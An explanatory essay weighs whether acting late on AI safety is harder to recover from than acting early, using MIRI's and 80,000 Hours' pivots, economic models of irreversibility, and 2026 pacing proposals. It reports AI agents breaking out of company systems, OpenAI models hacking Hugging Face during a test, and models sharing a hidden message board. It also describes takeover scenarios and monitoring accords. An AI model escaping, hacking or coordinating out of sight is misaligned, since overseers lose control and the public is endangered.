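# Whether acting too late on AI safety is harder to recover from than acting too early

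## What it means to change course too early or too late

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing harm on a very large scale, including human extinction. The work ranges from technical research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) to laws, treaties and public campaigning. The people who do and fund this work have to choose when to act as well as how, without knowing when dangerous systems will exist. Their estimates of that date are called *timelines*.

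A *pivot* is a large, deliberate change that an organisation, a funder or a whole movement makes in its work because of what it believes about timelines. An *early error* is a pivot made before the danger is near enough to call for it, and a *late error* is a pivot made too late to have its full effect. Many people who plan AI safety work think late errors are much worse, because acting late risks an irreversible catastrophe while acting early only wastes resources. This is the *asymmetry premise*. Someone who accepts it and is unsure about timelines will lean towards acting now. If the premise is false, that person may use up trust, money or staff years before they are needed.

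### Two pivots

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, has changed course several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. For most of the next two decades it did research and spoke mainly to technical audiences. In 2020 it said that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

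MIRI changed course in 2023. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research from then on, and in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) it called them its "new top priority". It sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the objective as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development "before it is too late".

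MIRI made this change because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had gained some hope that governments would act. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Only the surprise about the models bears on timelines. The rest is evidence that people would listen, and MIRI was relying on that too. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI had more to offer through research over the medium to long term.

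In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would commit its new work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The organization had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so its values had not changed, but it now thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. It also thought the opportunity for influence would end once laws and norms had settled.

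80,000 Hours acknowledged that it would do little or no research on careers outside AI, which would leave those areas more neglected, and described itself as "taking a bet". Parts of the change are easy to reverse, since the old articles stayed online and the job board still listed other roles, though with a higher bar. Damage to its reputation would be harder to undo. If an adviser bases its strategy on AGI arriving by 2030 and AI progress then levels off, people may trust it less on every subject, including AI. 80,000 Hours planned to work out in advance which signs would show that the strategy was failing, but it also set a reasonably high threshold for changing course again.

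### Why nobody knows which error they are making

MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023 on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, and one person expected it to take 52 years. Their answers varied this much even though they worked at the same small institute and had much the same evidence.

Suppose a campaign for an international treaty takes ten years to succeed. A campaign that began in 2023 would have started about a year too late if the median answer is right, and about four decades earlier than it had to if the longest answer is right.

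Later estimates still disagree. In *The Problem*, a MIRI introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would have been only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) saw no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. Even Decker's disagreement with the others is smaller than it looks, because three years is a short time to train researchers or negotiate a treaty.

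Someone who changes course too early finds out when the expected date passes and nothing has happened, while someone who changes course too late may not find out until the danger has arrived. This is a large part of why being late is the more frightening mistake.

### The premise in its strongest form

The boldest recent statement of the premise comes from Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (10 November 2026), a list of quickly written points, Grace called the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. Many people worry that governments will write the wrong rules. Grace answers that bad rules will very often do their harm by slowing AI more than anyone intended, so most of that harm also belongs with the small stakes of overregulation. Grace also argues that a halt would not last forever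 by accident, because people who want what AI can offer are unlikely to forget about it.

Grace treated the comparison as obvious and gave no numbers, but the reasoning can be filled in. A year of needless delay postpones new medicines and wealth by a year, and some people die who would have lived, while extinction takes away every later year as well. By that reasoning, the two harms would balance only if the delay were enormously long or the chance of extinction were very small.

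One objection is that the delay would not end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives AI's current speed, and that a pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter" from which restarting would be hard. wolajacy also holds that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. On this view, acting too early is the irreversible error. But wolajacy grants that cheaper computing pushes AI forward in the long run whatever investors do, so the economic argument better supports a long delay than a permanent loss.

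Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion because preparation takes time. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity has in effect already lost once a hostile superintelligence exists, so the response has to be ready beforehand. They doubt that any unmistakable alarm will come first, and they expect a lesser disaster to help only if people have prepared to use it. They therefore want mobilising to start "as soon as possible". A year after the book's publication, when AI agents were breaking out of company systems and onto the internet, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) were still asking for everyone to help. Their argument goes further than the premise requires, because they also hold that mobilising early increases what people will be able to do later.

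Three separate claims make up the premise:

1. Nobody can undo a late error.
2. An early error costs only resources, and the resources grow back.
3. An early error leaves *later capacity* intact, that is, the allies, trust, money, staff and legal powers that will be available when the danger comes.

The claim about later capacity is broader than the claim about resources, because it covers unintended losses as well as what a pivot spends. A campaign that loses its million-dollar budget can raise the money again within a few years. But if it has also convinced half a legislature that AI safety is the other party's cause, more money will not repair that.

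### The error and the catastrophe

Grace compares two states of the world, one with too much regulation and one with too little. A pivot is an action that can lead to either. A movement that campaigns for strict rules before there is persuasive evidence may discredit itself and be ignored when that evidence arrives, so pivoting too early can result in too little regulation. Even if Grace is right about the stakes, pivoting early could still be the more dangerous choice for a particular actor in a particular year.

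Extinction is irreversible, but changing course too late does not necessarily lead to it. Recovery becomes impossible only after the *point of no return*, when no available action can prevent the catastrophe, even if it has not happened yet. A pivot can come years after the best moment and still fall before that point. It then achieves less than it could have, perhaps much less, but it may still be enough to prevent the catastrophe.

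The AI safety field may already have changed course too late once. In *robo's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, robo (2024) complained that people who wanted to stop dangerous AI spent 2013 to 2023 researching how to build AI. In robo's view, they thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban, and they had no plan ready when the public turned out to be fairly receptive. If that is right, the turn to policy in 2023 came several years too late. The delay did not shut the field out of policy, since MIRI still found senators willing to listen. But this is only weak evidence that acting late is recoverable, because the worst effects of the delay may not have appeared yet. If governments eventually agree on limits two years after the point of no return, the delay will have been fatal.

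Either error should be judged by whether it is *recoverable*, meaning that the actor can undo the damage in time to do what was needed. Suppose an organisation loses the trust of legislators through a false alarm and needs six years to win it back. The error is recoverable if dangerous AI is ten years away, but if it is four years away, the error is as final as acting too late. Short timelines are the usual reason for acting early, but they also leave less time to repair any damage from doing so.

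Scott Alexander, an essayist long involved in the debate, expects this kind of damage. According to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), the community thought until about 2023 that a global pause was unlikely, so it prepared a fallback in which the companies most concerned about alignment would use whatever lead they had to do safety research at the last moment. The community rightly put more effort into seeking a pause after ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that some people would now give up the fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause, for example by urging every safety-minded employee to leave the leading companies. If those employees leave and the race continues, they will not be there to help in the last months before superintelligence. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how likely a pause is and how much resignations would help bring it about, and people in the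 field disagree sharply about both.

### Different pivots, different damage

The answer may depend on the kind of pivot. Moving researchers from one problem to another looks fairly safe, since people can usually move back, but a line of research that loses its few specialists may take years to revive. A reader of MIRI's update on another forum asked whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do policy work, and a second predicted that the pivot would win little political influence and put others off technical research.

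Public campaigning puts credibility at risk. In the discussion under the original MIRI update, one commenter worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment is hard and there was then progress, real or apparent, in the next few years, MIRI and its allies might lose so much credibility that they could never pivot to another message. Others replied that MIRI should say what it believes, that people ought to trust it less if it proved wrong, and that its case did not rest on that point alone. These replies defend honesty well, but they don't show that lost credibility would be any easier to recover.

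Whether a company or government can pause the development of more powerful AI systems more than once may depend on how the pause is designed. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) answers Alexander with a version in which one company stops training, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) proposes a similar exit for a whole country. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China, then resume as slowly as it safely can if the talks fail. Both plans include a way to resume that is meant to make pausing too early a recoverable error.

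For a funder, the tradeoff between spending early and spending late is easier to see but just as hard to resolve. Money spent this year won't be available in 2030, and investment returns may or may not replace it by then. But a grant can also produce lasting benefits, such as a trained researcher or an institution with a reputation, and these may be worth more in 2030 than the money would have been.

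## A decision model in which both errors can be irreversible

Economists have studied choices of this kind since the 1970s, mostly using wilderness and pollution as examples. A planner can act now or wait, will know more later, and may be unable to undo the choice. One kind of irreversibility in these problems favors acting now and the other favors waiting, so the right choice depends on the details of the case.

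### Irreversible damage and sunk costs

Suppose a developer could turn a wild valley into a resort worth 60 units. If left wild, the valley is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing to later generations, and people will know which in a few years. The wild valley is worth 50 on average, so a planner who compares only the averages builds the resort now. A planner who waits can keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the resort if it is worth nothing, which averages 80. That is 20 more than building now, so waiting is better if the delay loses less than 20. The extra 20 is *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

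Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument for protecting natural areas, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extended it to cases where the irreversible mistake is a failure to act. A government that controls pollution in a lake can lift the controls if it learns that the lake was in no danger, but if it does nothing and the lake dies, controls come too late. The asymmetry premise holds in this example because early controls cost money but don't prevent later ones.

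Acting early can be irreversible too. A power company that installs filters cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Economists call such spending a *sunk cost*, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave the standard account in their 1994 textbook on investment. Such costs are a reason to wait. A company that opens a copper mine loses most of its outlay if the price of copper falls, so it should hold off until the mine looks a good deal better than break-even.

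Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, combined lasting damage and sunk costs in one model, and Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gave a simple numerical example. A policy that would end the emission of a pollutant costs $2 billion, all of it sunk. Each ton of accumulated pollutant does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours adopting the policy now, since its benefits are $2.5 billion. But waiting ten years saves $1.330 billion on average, because the government may never have to pay, and adds $1.243 billion of damage, so waiting is better by $87 million.

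Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. The government should act at once if the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, which raises the damage from waiting to $1.492 billion, or if it could recover 90% of the policy's cost by cancelling it. The speed of learning matters as much. In Pindyck's formula, waiting is better by about $216 million if the wait is five years, but acting now is better by about $107 million if the wait is twenty years.

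Pindyck also varied the uncertainty. When the future damage is either $0 or $40 a ton, the average is the same but the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. The government would act in the bad case whether or not it waited, so the advantage comes from avoiding a policy it would regret in the good case. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". Someone considering an early pivot would similarly need to ask how much they would regret it if the danger turned out to be far away.

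In a later review, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006), Pindyck adds that faster learning raises both the cost and the benefit of acting now, so it does not favour one side in general. In several of the climate models he reviews, going slowly was the better policy, because warming is gradual and governments could always cut emissions a little more later. In Pindyck's own 1998 model, more uncertainty likewise always leads to more delay, because a short delay adds only a short period of pollution, while adopting the policy commits society to all of its future costs. This reasoning fails near a point of no return, where even a short delay can cause a disaster that can't be undone. Tsur and Zemel modelled a disaster that strikes once pollution passes an unknown level, and found that the best policy was very cautious.

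### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

A planner who expects to learn more should sometimes be more cautious in the meantime and sometimes less. In 1980 Larry Epstein gave a general test for deciding which. Let *a* be the amount the planner consumes or pollutes now, and let *J*(*a*, *π*) be the best result the planner can expect after that choice, given beliefs *π* about the state of the world. Better information spreads the planner's possible later beliefs further apart without changing their average. If the marginal value of *a* (the derivative of *J* with respect to *a*) is concave in *π*, this spread lowers its average, and the planner should choose a smaller *a*. If it is convex, the planner should choose a larger one.

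The test depends on the difference between two convex functions, and it gives no answer when that difference is neither convex nor concave, which is often the case. De Lara (2018) explains in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* that such a difference need not be either, and that it is hard to trace back to anything simple about what the planner wants.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, solved one important case, a product whose harm depends on how much of it people have consumed in total. Better science in the future lets society fit its response to the true risk, which is a reason to put off sacrifices. But people who expect to respond to news will also take on more risk later, which is a reason to consume less now. The second effect is larger only if people's prudence (how strongly they save against an uncertain future) is more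 than twice their aversion to risk. In a standard family of utility functions, this requires relative risk aversion below one. Gollier and colleagues call such conditions "quite restrictive but plausible", and the comparison is much the same whether or not they add an irreversibility constraint.

In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) find that the original result holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

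Another exception, which matters more for AI, arises when people can learn about a risk only by taking it, because caution then also slows the learning. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that information arrives with time or from separate research, whatever the planner does.

### Learning about AI by using it

The economist Joshua Gans modeled this possibility after a 2023 open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) describes a single planner who decides how widely society uses AI in each of two periods, from not at all (0) to fully (1). Each unit of use brings a benefit *v* and may also cause a larger harm *h*. The planner initially believes the harm is real with probability *μ*. (Gans writes *b* and *d* for *v* and *h*, but *b* has another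 meaning below.) If the harm is real, the chance of detecting it in the first period equals the rate of use, so full use is certain to reveal it and zero use cannot.

Suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. Full use then yields *v* − *μh* on average at first, and *v* again in the second period if no harm appeared. If *δ* is the weight on the second period, going ahead is worthwhile when

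*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*v* / (*h* + *δv*).

(Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) With a benefit of 1, a harm of 3 and a weight of 0.9, a planner who cannot learn should use AI only if the probability of harm is below 33%. A planner who learns through use should use it at probabilities up to about 49%, because above 33% the chance to learn is worth an expected loss in the first period.

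Now suppose that nobody can undo the first period's use. With the same numbers, full use at the start is right only if the probability of harm is below about 21%. At 30%, a planner who could not learn would still adopt AI fully, but because early use is irreversible, the best choice for one who can learn is to begin at about 59% of full use and expand if no harm appears. At 35%, a planner who could not learn would use no AI, but one who can should still begin at about 46% because of the value of learning.

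Gans contrasts this with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which the harms of AI become known over time whether or not anyone uses it. There is then no reason to use AI to learn about it, and irreversibility favours delay. The disagreement is partly empirical. Laboratory tests may show whether an AI model will help someone make a weapon, but they are less likely to show how schools or labour markets will adjust to AI.

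The model fits ordinary harms better than extinction. Gans mainly had lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind, and in the model learning helps because people can withdraw AI once the harm has appeared. If AI kills everyone before there is a clear sign of the danger, there is no second period in which to withdraw it. People could still learn something about extreme risks from using AI if weaker systems show milder versions of the same failures, as the AI agents that broke out of company systems in 2026 may have done. In that case, pausing too early would mean losing some knowledge as well as some products.

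### When it is better to act now

In all these models, acting early means losing money, output or information. These losses stop mattering when the stakes are high enough. If the damage in Pindyck's pollution example were a thousand times greater, the government would act at once and the $2 billion would hardly matter. An early pivot in AI safety might destroy the means of acting later, which would be worse. A small model illustrates how much difference this makes, though nobody has measured the quantities in it.

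An organisation can pivot now or wait. With probability *p* the danger comes soon, and only a pivot made now would be in time. Otherwise it comes later, and a later pivot would be in time. A timely pivot reduces the chance of catastrophe by *D*, and a catastrophe causes a loss of *L*, so the expected benefit of a timely pivot is *DL*. If the organisation pivots now and the danger comes later, it wastes resources worth *c*, and with probability *b* it also ruins the later pivot. If it waits and the danger comes soon, it pivots late and gets only a share *s* of the benefit.

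| | Danger comes soon | Danger comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot now | *DL* | (1 − *b*)*DL* − *c* |
| Wait | *sDL* | *DL* |

If the danger comes soon, pivoting now gains (1 − *s*)*DL* over waiting. If it comes later, pivoting now loses *bDL* + *c*. Weighting each by its probability and dividing through by (1 − *p*)*DL* gives the condition for acting now:

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *p*) > *b* + *c*/(*DL*).

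The case least favourable to waiting is one in which a late pivot achieves nothing (*s* = 0). If the wasted resources are also negligible, the condition becomes *p*/(1 − *p*) > *b*, or equivalently *p* > *b*/(1 + *b*). If early action never harms later action (*b* = 0), the organisation should act at almost any probability that danger is near. If early action has a one in four chance of ruining the later pivot (*b* = 0.25), *p* must be above 0.2, and if the chance is one in two (*b* = 0.5), *p* must be above one third.

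The asymmetry premise amounts to the claim that *b* is zero. The size of *L*, which people often cite in its defence, supports only part of that claim. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a timely pivot would reduce its probability by one percentage point, and a premature pivot would waste $100 million. Then *DL* is $1 trillion and *c*/(*DL*) is 0.0001. If *b* is zero, the organisation should act when the chance that the danger is near is at least one in ten thousand. If *b* is only 0.01, the threshold rises to about one in a hundred.

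Making the catastrophe a hundred times worse shrinks the term for wasted resources to almost nothing but doesn't change *b*. Ruining a later pivot and missing an early one lead to the same loss, a catastrophe that someone could have made less likely, so *L* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Katja Grace's argument that the stakes of overregulation are minuscule is therefore a good reason to ignore *c*, but it doesn't bear on *b*. Defending the premise requires evidence that early action rarely damages later action.

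Pindyck's 2006 review describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which a catastrophe reduces welfare to zero forever. If pollution makes that catastrophe much more likely, people should pollute less. But if its probability is the same whatever they do, they should pollute more, because caution gains them nothing. The catastrophe is equally severe in both cases, so the right policy depends on how much pollution changes its probability.

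People can therefore agree about timelines and stakes and still disagree about what to do. Suppose two directors of a campaign group both think there is a 15% chance that the danger is near. One puts the chance that a premature campaign would ruin a later one at 10%, which makes the threshold about 9%, and wants to start. The other puts it at 25%, which makes the threshold 20%, and wants to wait. More argument about how bad extinction would be won't resolve their disagreement.

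The premise also matters less to people who are confident that timelines are short. Once *p* is above one half, acting now is better even if it is certain to ruin the later pivot, as long as a late pivot would achieve nothing and the wasted resources are negligible. People who think the danger is probably some way off do need *b* to be small. Waiting is more attractive if *s* is above zero, and how large *s* might be depends mainly on how fast AI advances.

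### What counts towards *b*

Only damage that the organisation cannot repair in time for the later pivot belongs in *b*, and the pivot itself takes time. If winning back legislators' trust takes six years and negotiating a treaty takes another four, a false alarm may be fatal even when the danger is eight years away.

Partial damage counts in proportion to its size. A premature campaign that is certain to halve the effect of the later one has a *b* of 0.5, the same as a campaign with an even chance of eliminating that effect.

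Early action can also help later action, so *b* can be negative. Staff who run a failed campaign may learn how legislatures work, meet officials who will matter later and leave draft laws ready for use. If a premature pivot makes the later one a fifth more effective, *b* is −0.2. When that gain is worth more than the wasted resources, the organisation should act now even if it is sure that the danger is far away.

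Most premature pivots could either hurt or help a later one. Suppose a premature campaign has a 30% chance of ruining the later campaign and a 70% chance of making it 20% more effective. Then *b* is 0.3 − (0.7 × 0.2), or 0.16, and the organisation should act if *p* is above about 14%. This threshold would be wrong if *b* included only the backlash or only the benefit of practice.

### What the model leaves out

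The model's most serious omission is that a pivot may change *p*. A campaign that slows AI down makes it less likely that the danger comes soon, and a warning that attracts investors or rival governments may make it more likely. Putting a new value of *p* into the condition would not be enough, because the model includes only how much a pivot reduces the chance of catastrophe, not how large that chance was to begin with. If an early warning speeds up AI, everyone else working on safety also has less time, and the table omits that loss.

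The model also assumes that a timely pivot is equally valuable whenever it comes. Governments may be more willing to listen once the danger is obvious, which would make the later pivot more valuable and mean that ruining it does more harm. With a *b* of 0.25, a later pivot twice as effective as the one available now would raise the threshold from 20% to about 33%. If AI companies have become too powerful to regulate by then, the later pivot is less valuable and the threshold falls.

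An organisation that waits may also fail to notice when it should pivot. The table gives waiting the full *DL* when the danger comes later, which assumes the organisation will pivot at the right time. MIRI's poll of its researchers showed that people with the same evidence can disagree by decades about when that time will be. If an organisation that has already pivoted could stay in position, the risk of missing the right time is a reason to pivot early.

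In practice, an organisation makes this choice more than once and can revise its estimate every year. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government that also revises its estimate over time. The government does not know whether the costs of pollution are trending up or down, so it watches them and acts once it is confident enough that they are rising. Noisier costs make it wait longer on average, while a bigger gap between the two possible trends makes it act sooner. The confidence it requires rises over time, but this result may not carry over to AI, because the model has no final date after which action is useless.

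A partial pivot is also possible. Pindyck let the government in the pollution example cut emissions partly, at a cost that rises with the size of the cut. Waiting is better when the first ton costs $4,000 to remove, but an immediate partial cut is better when it costs $1,000. An AI safety organisation might likewise draft a treaty or train a few negotiators without staking its reputation on a prediction. Such steps make a late pivot more effective and carry little risk of backlash.

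Finally, the model has one decision-maker, as Gans's does, while AI safety has many. An organisation that uses up all its credibility on an early campaign may have no later plans that this would harm. If legislators then stop listening to every group that talks about AI risk, the damage falls mostly on other groups, and the organisation will underestimate *b* unless it counts their later pivots as well as its own.

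## When a late change of course can no longer be repaired

In the decision model, changing course late brings a share *s* of the benefit of changing course in time. This share shrinks as the danger gets closer, and it can reach zero while ordinary life continues.

### How late action loses its effect

Many safety measures take years to prepare. Suppose the point of no return comes at the end of 2030. Work on a treaty that takes ten years to campaign for and negotiate had to begin by the end of 2020. Work on a law that takes three years to pass and put into force has to begin by the end of 2027. An order to stop training new models can wait until the end of November 2030 if companies can comply within a month. An organisation that changes course in 2028 is too late for the treaty and the law, but it can still push for the order.

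Measures that work at short notice tend to be crude. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting non-profit, set out four ways for the American government to slow its AI companies. They think the government could immediately order companies to stop improving their best models and spend all their computing power on serving customers, with almost no preparation. They prefer a cap on the risk each company may take, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as measured by outside assessors. Companies could then keep advancing wherever they had a strong case that it was safe. But competent assessors and a way of measuring the risk both take time to develop, so a government that starts late can only order companies to stop.

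Dangerous systems also spread. A rule that binds one company works only while that company controls the system. Once a thief has copied the model, or a rival has trained its own, someone has to persuade or stop each new owner separately. Lifland and colleagues note that Chinese companies can steal American models and methods, or train their own models on the outputs of American ones. They conclude that an American slowdown would slow China too, because there would be less to copy. But China would keep whatever it had already copied.

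Enforcement also gets harder with time. Governments can hope to police AI development because the most powerful systems need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the requirement fell by two thirds every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years, and inspectors would have to look for it in thousands of ordinary data centres. This matters less if only the latest systems are dangerous, because inspectors can keep watching the largest sites. But if some fixed level of ability is enough for a catastrophe, more people will be able to reach it each year, and a limit that was enforceable in 2027 may not be in 2031.

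### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people planning their careers around AI often have the wrong date in mind and should plan for the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before any AI holds political power, and even before anyone deploys a superhuman one.

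In one of his scenarios, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent that nobody knows how to align, and still keeps it isolated from the outside world. Other developers will soon have their own agents and will release them, because there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only the first developer's agent could oppose those agents, and it is unaligned too. At this point people have already lost, even though nobody has died, the economy is running normally and the AIs might need years to conquer the world.

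A plan that looks sensible can fail because the point of no return may come years before the takeover itself. Suppose someone expects a takeover in fifteen years and spends ten of them training for a career in AI policy. If the point of no return comes six years before the takeover, they finish training a year too late, even though the plan seemed to leave five years for useful work.

Kokotajlo's test is a loss of significant influence, which is slightly weaker than losing all ability to prevent catastrophe, and he allows that influence may fade over several years. An organisation that fears the date has already passed should still plan as if it hasn't, because its choices make no difference otherwise. It should also check which of its options will expire first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply a similar check when they ask which problems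 people can leave for an aligned superintelligence to solve, considering, among other things, which opportunities close early.

### How much time late measures buy

Someone who changes course late can try to delay the point of no return. One way is to require AI companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, and it had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks.

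The next day Lifland published estimates of what these steps would achieve. The estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI will speed up AI research.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

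Postponing a single pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The gap between the measures makes sense if AI is doing much of the research, because each new model helps to produce its successor and a wait that applies to every model adds a delay each time. In the table, the first milestone moves by roughly the length of one wait and the second by nearly two. Postponing one run causes a single delay, during which the company's other research continues.

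Lifland acknowledges that the estimates for the longer wait are generous. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might improve its models in small steps without ever waiting. The 14-day figures assume that the wait continues throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All the numbers are medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could be much longer or shorter.

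They also depend on AI becoming very useful for AI research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that AI will improve itself as rapidly as many researchers expect. If he is right, companies would lose little by keeping new models out of research, and the waits would gain less time than the table shows. That would hardly be bad news, though, because there would be more time to begin with.

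In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow to 50, and after the new essay he changed the 50 to 85. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, follow once self-improvement takes off, but six 14-day waits would still total only twelve weeks.

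The value of a few months' delay depends on what people can finish in that time. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The longest delay in the table is less than half a year. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a stricter policy, a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. The company in their example spends 64%. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the period of very rapid self-improvement) by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

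Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably can't do it alone. Parrack (2026) is less worried about the lead, arguing in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which a slowdown would not take away. But even if the United States can slow down without losing its advantage, it may not be able to slow down for long enough.

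A short delay is worth most when something useful is almost ready. Suppose engineers need four more months to finish a system for checking that no country is secretly training a forbidden model, and the point of no return is three months away. A two-month delay would let them finish in time. If the system needed another four years, the same delay would help very little. How much a late change of course can achieve therefore depends on how much work other people did earlier. Short delays can also be good practice. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly because the company will learn how to carry one out.

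### The calls to slow AI in 2026

The largest attempt so far to slow AI at a late stage came in mid-2026. In June, Anthropic's research institute said it would work with others to "help build systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not commit anyone to begin a slowdown.

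Alarm then grew because OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI noticed only afterwards that models in training had had access to what was in effect a shared message board for months. Amodei gave the hack as one of two reasons for his September essay. The other was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He feared that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

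Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement that included China. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed it as fearmongering. In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman adds that pacing does not mean stopping, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown.

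Less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, on 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
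2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aims to hold a board committee meeting.

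None of this is legally binding. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The text leaves open whether the commitments will later become law. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the December promises are also voluntary and that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on the 31st, before any inspection has taken place.

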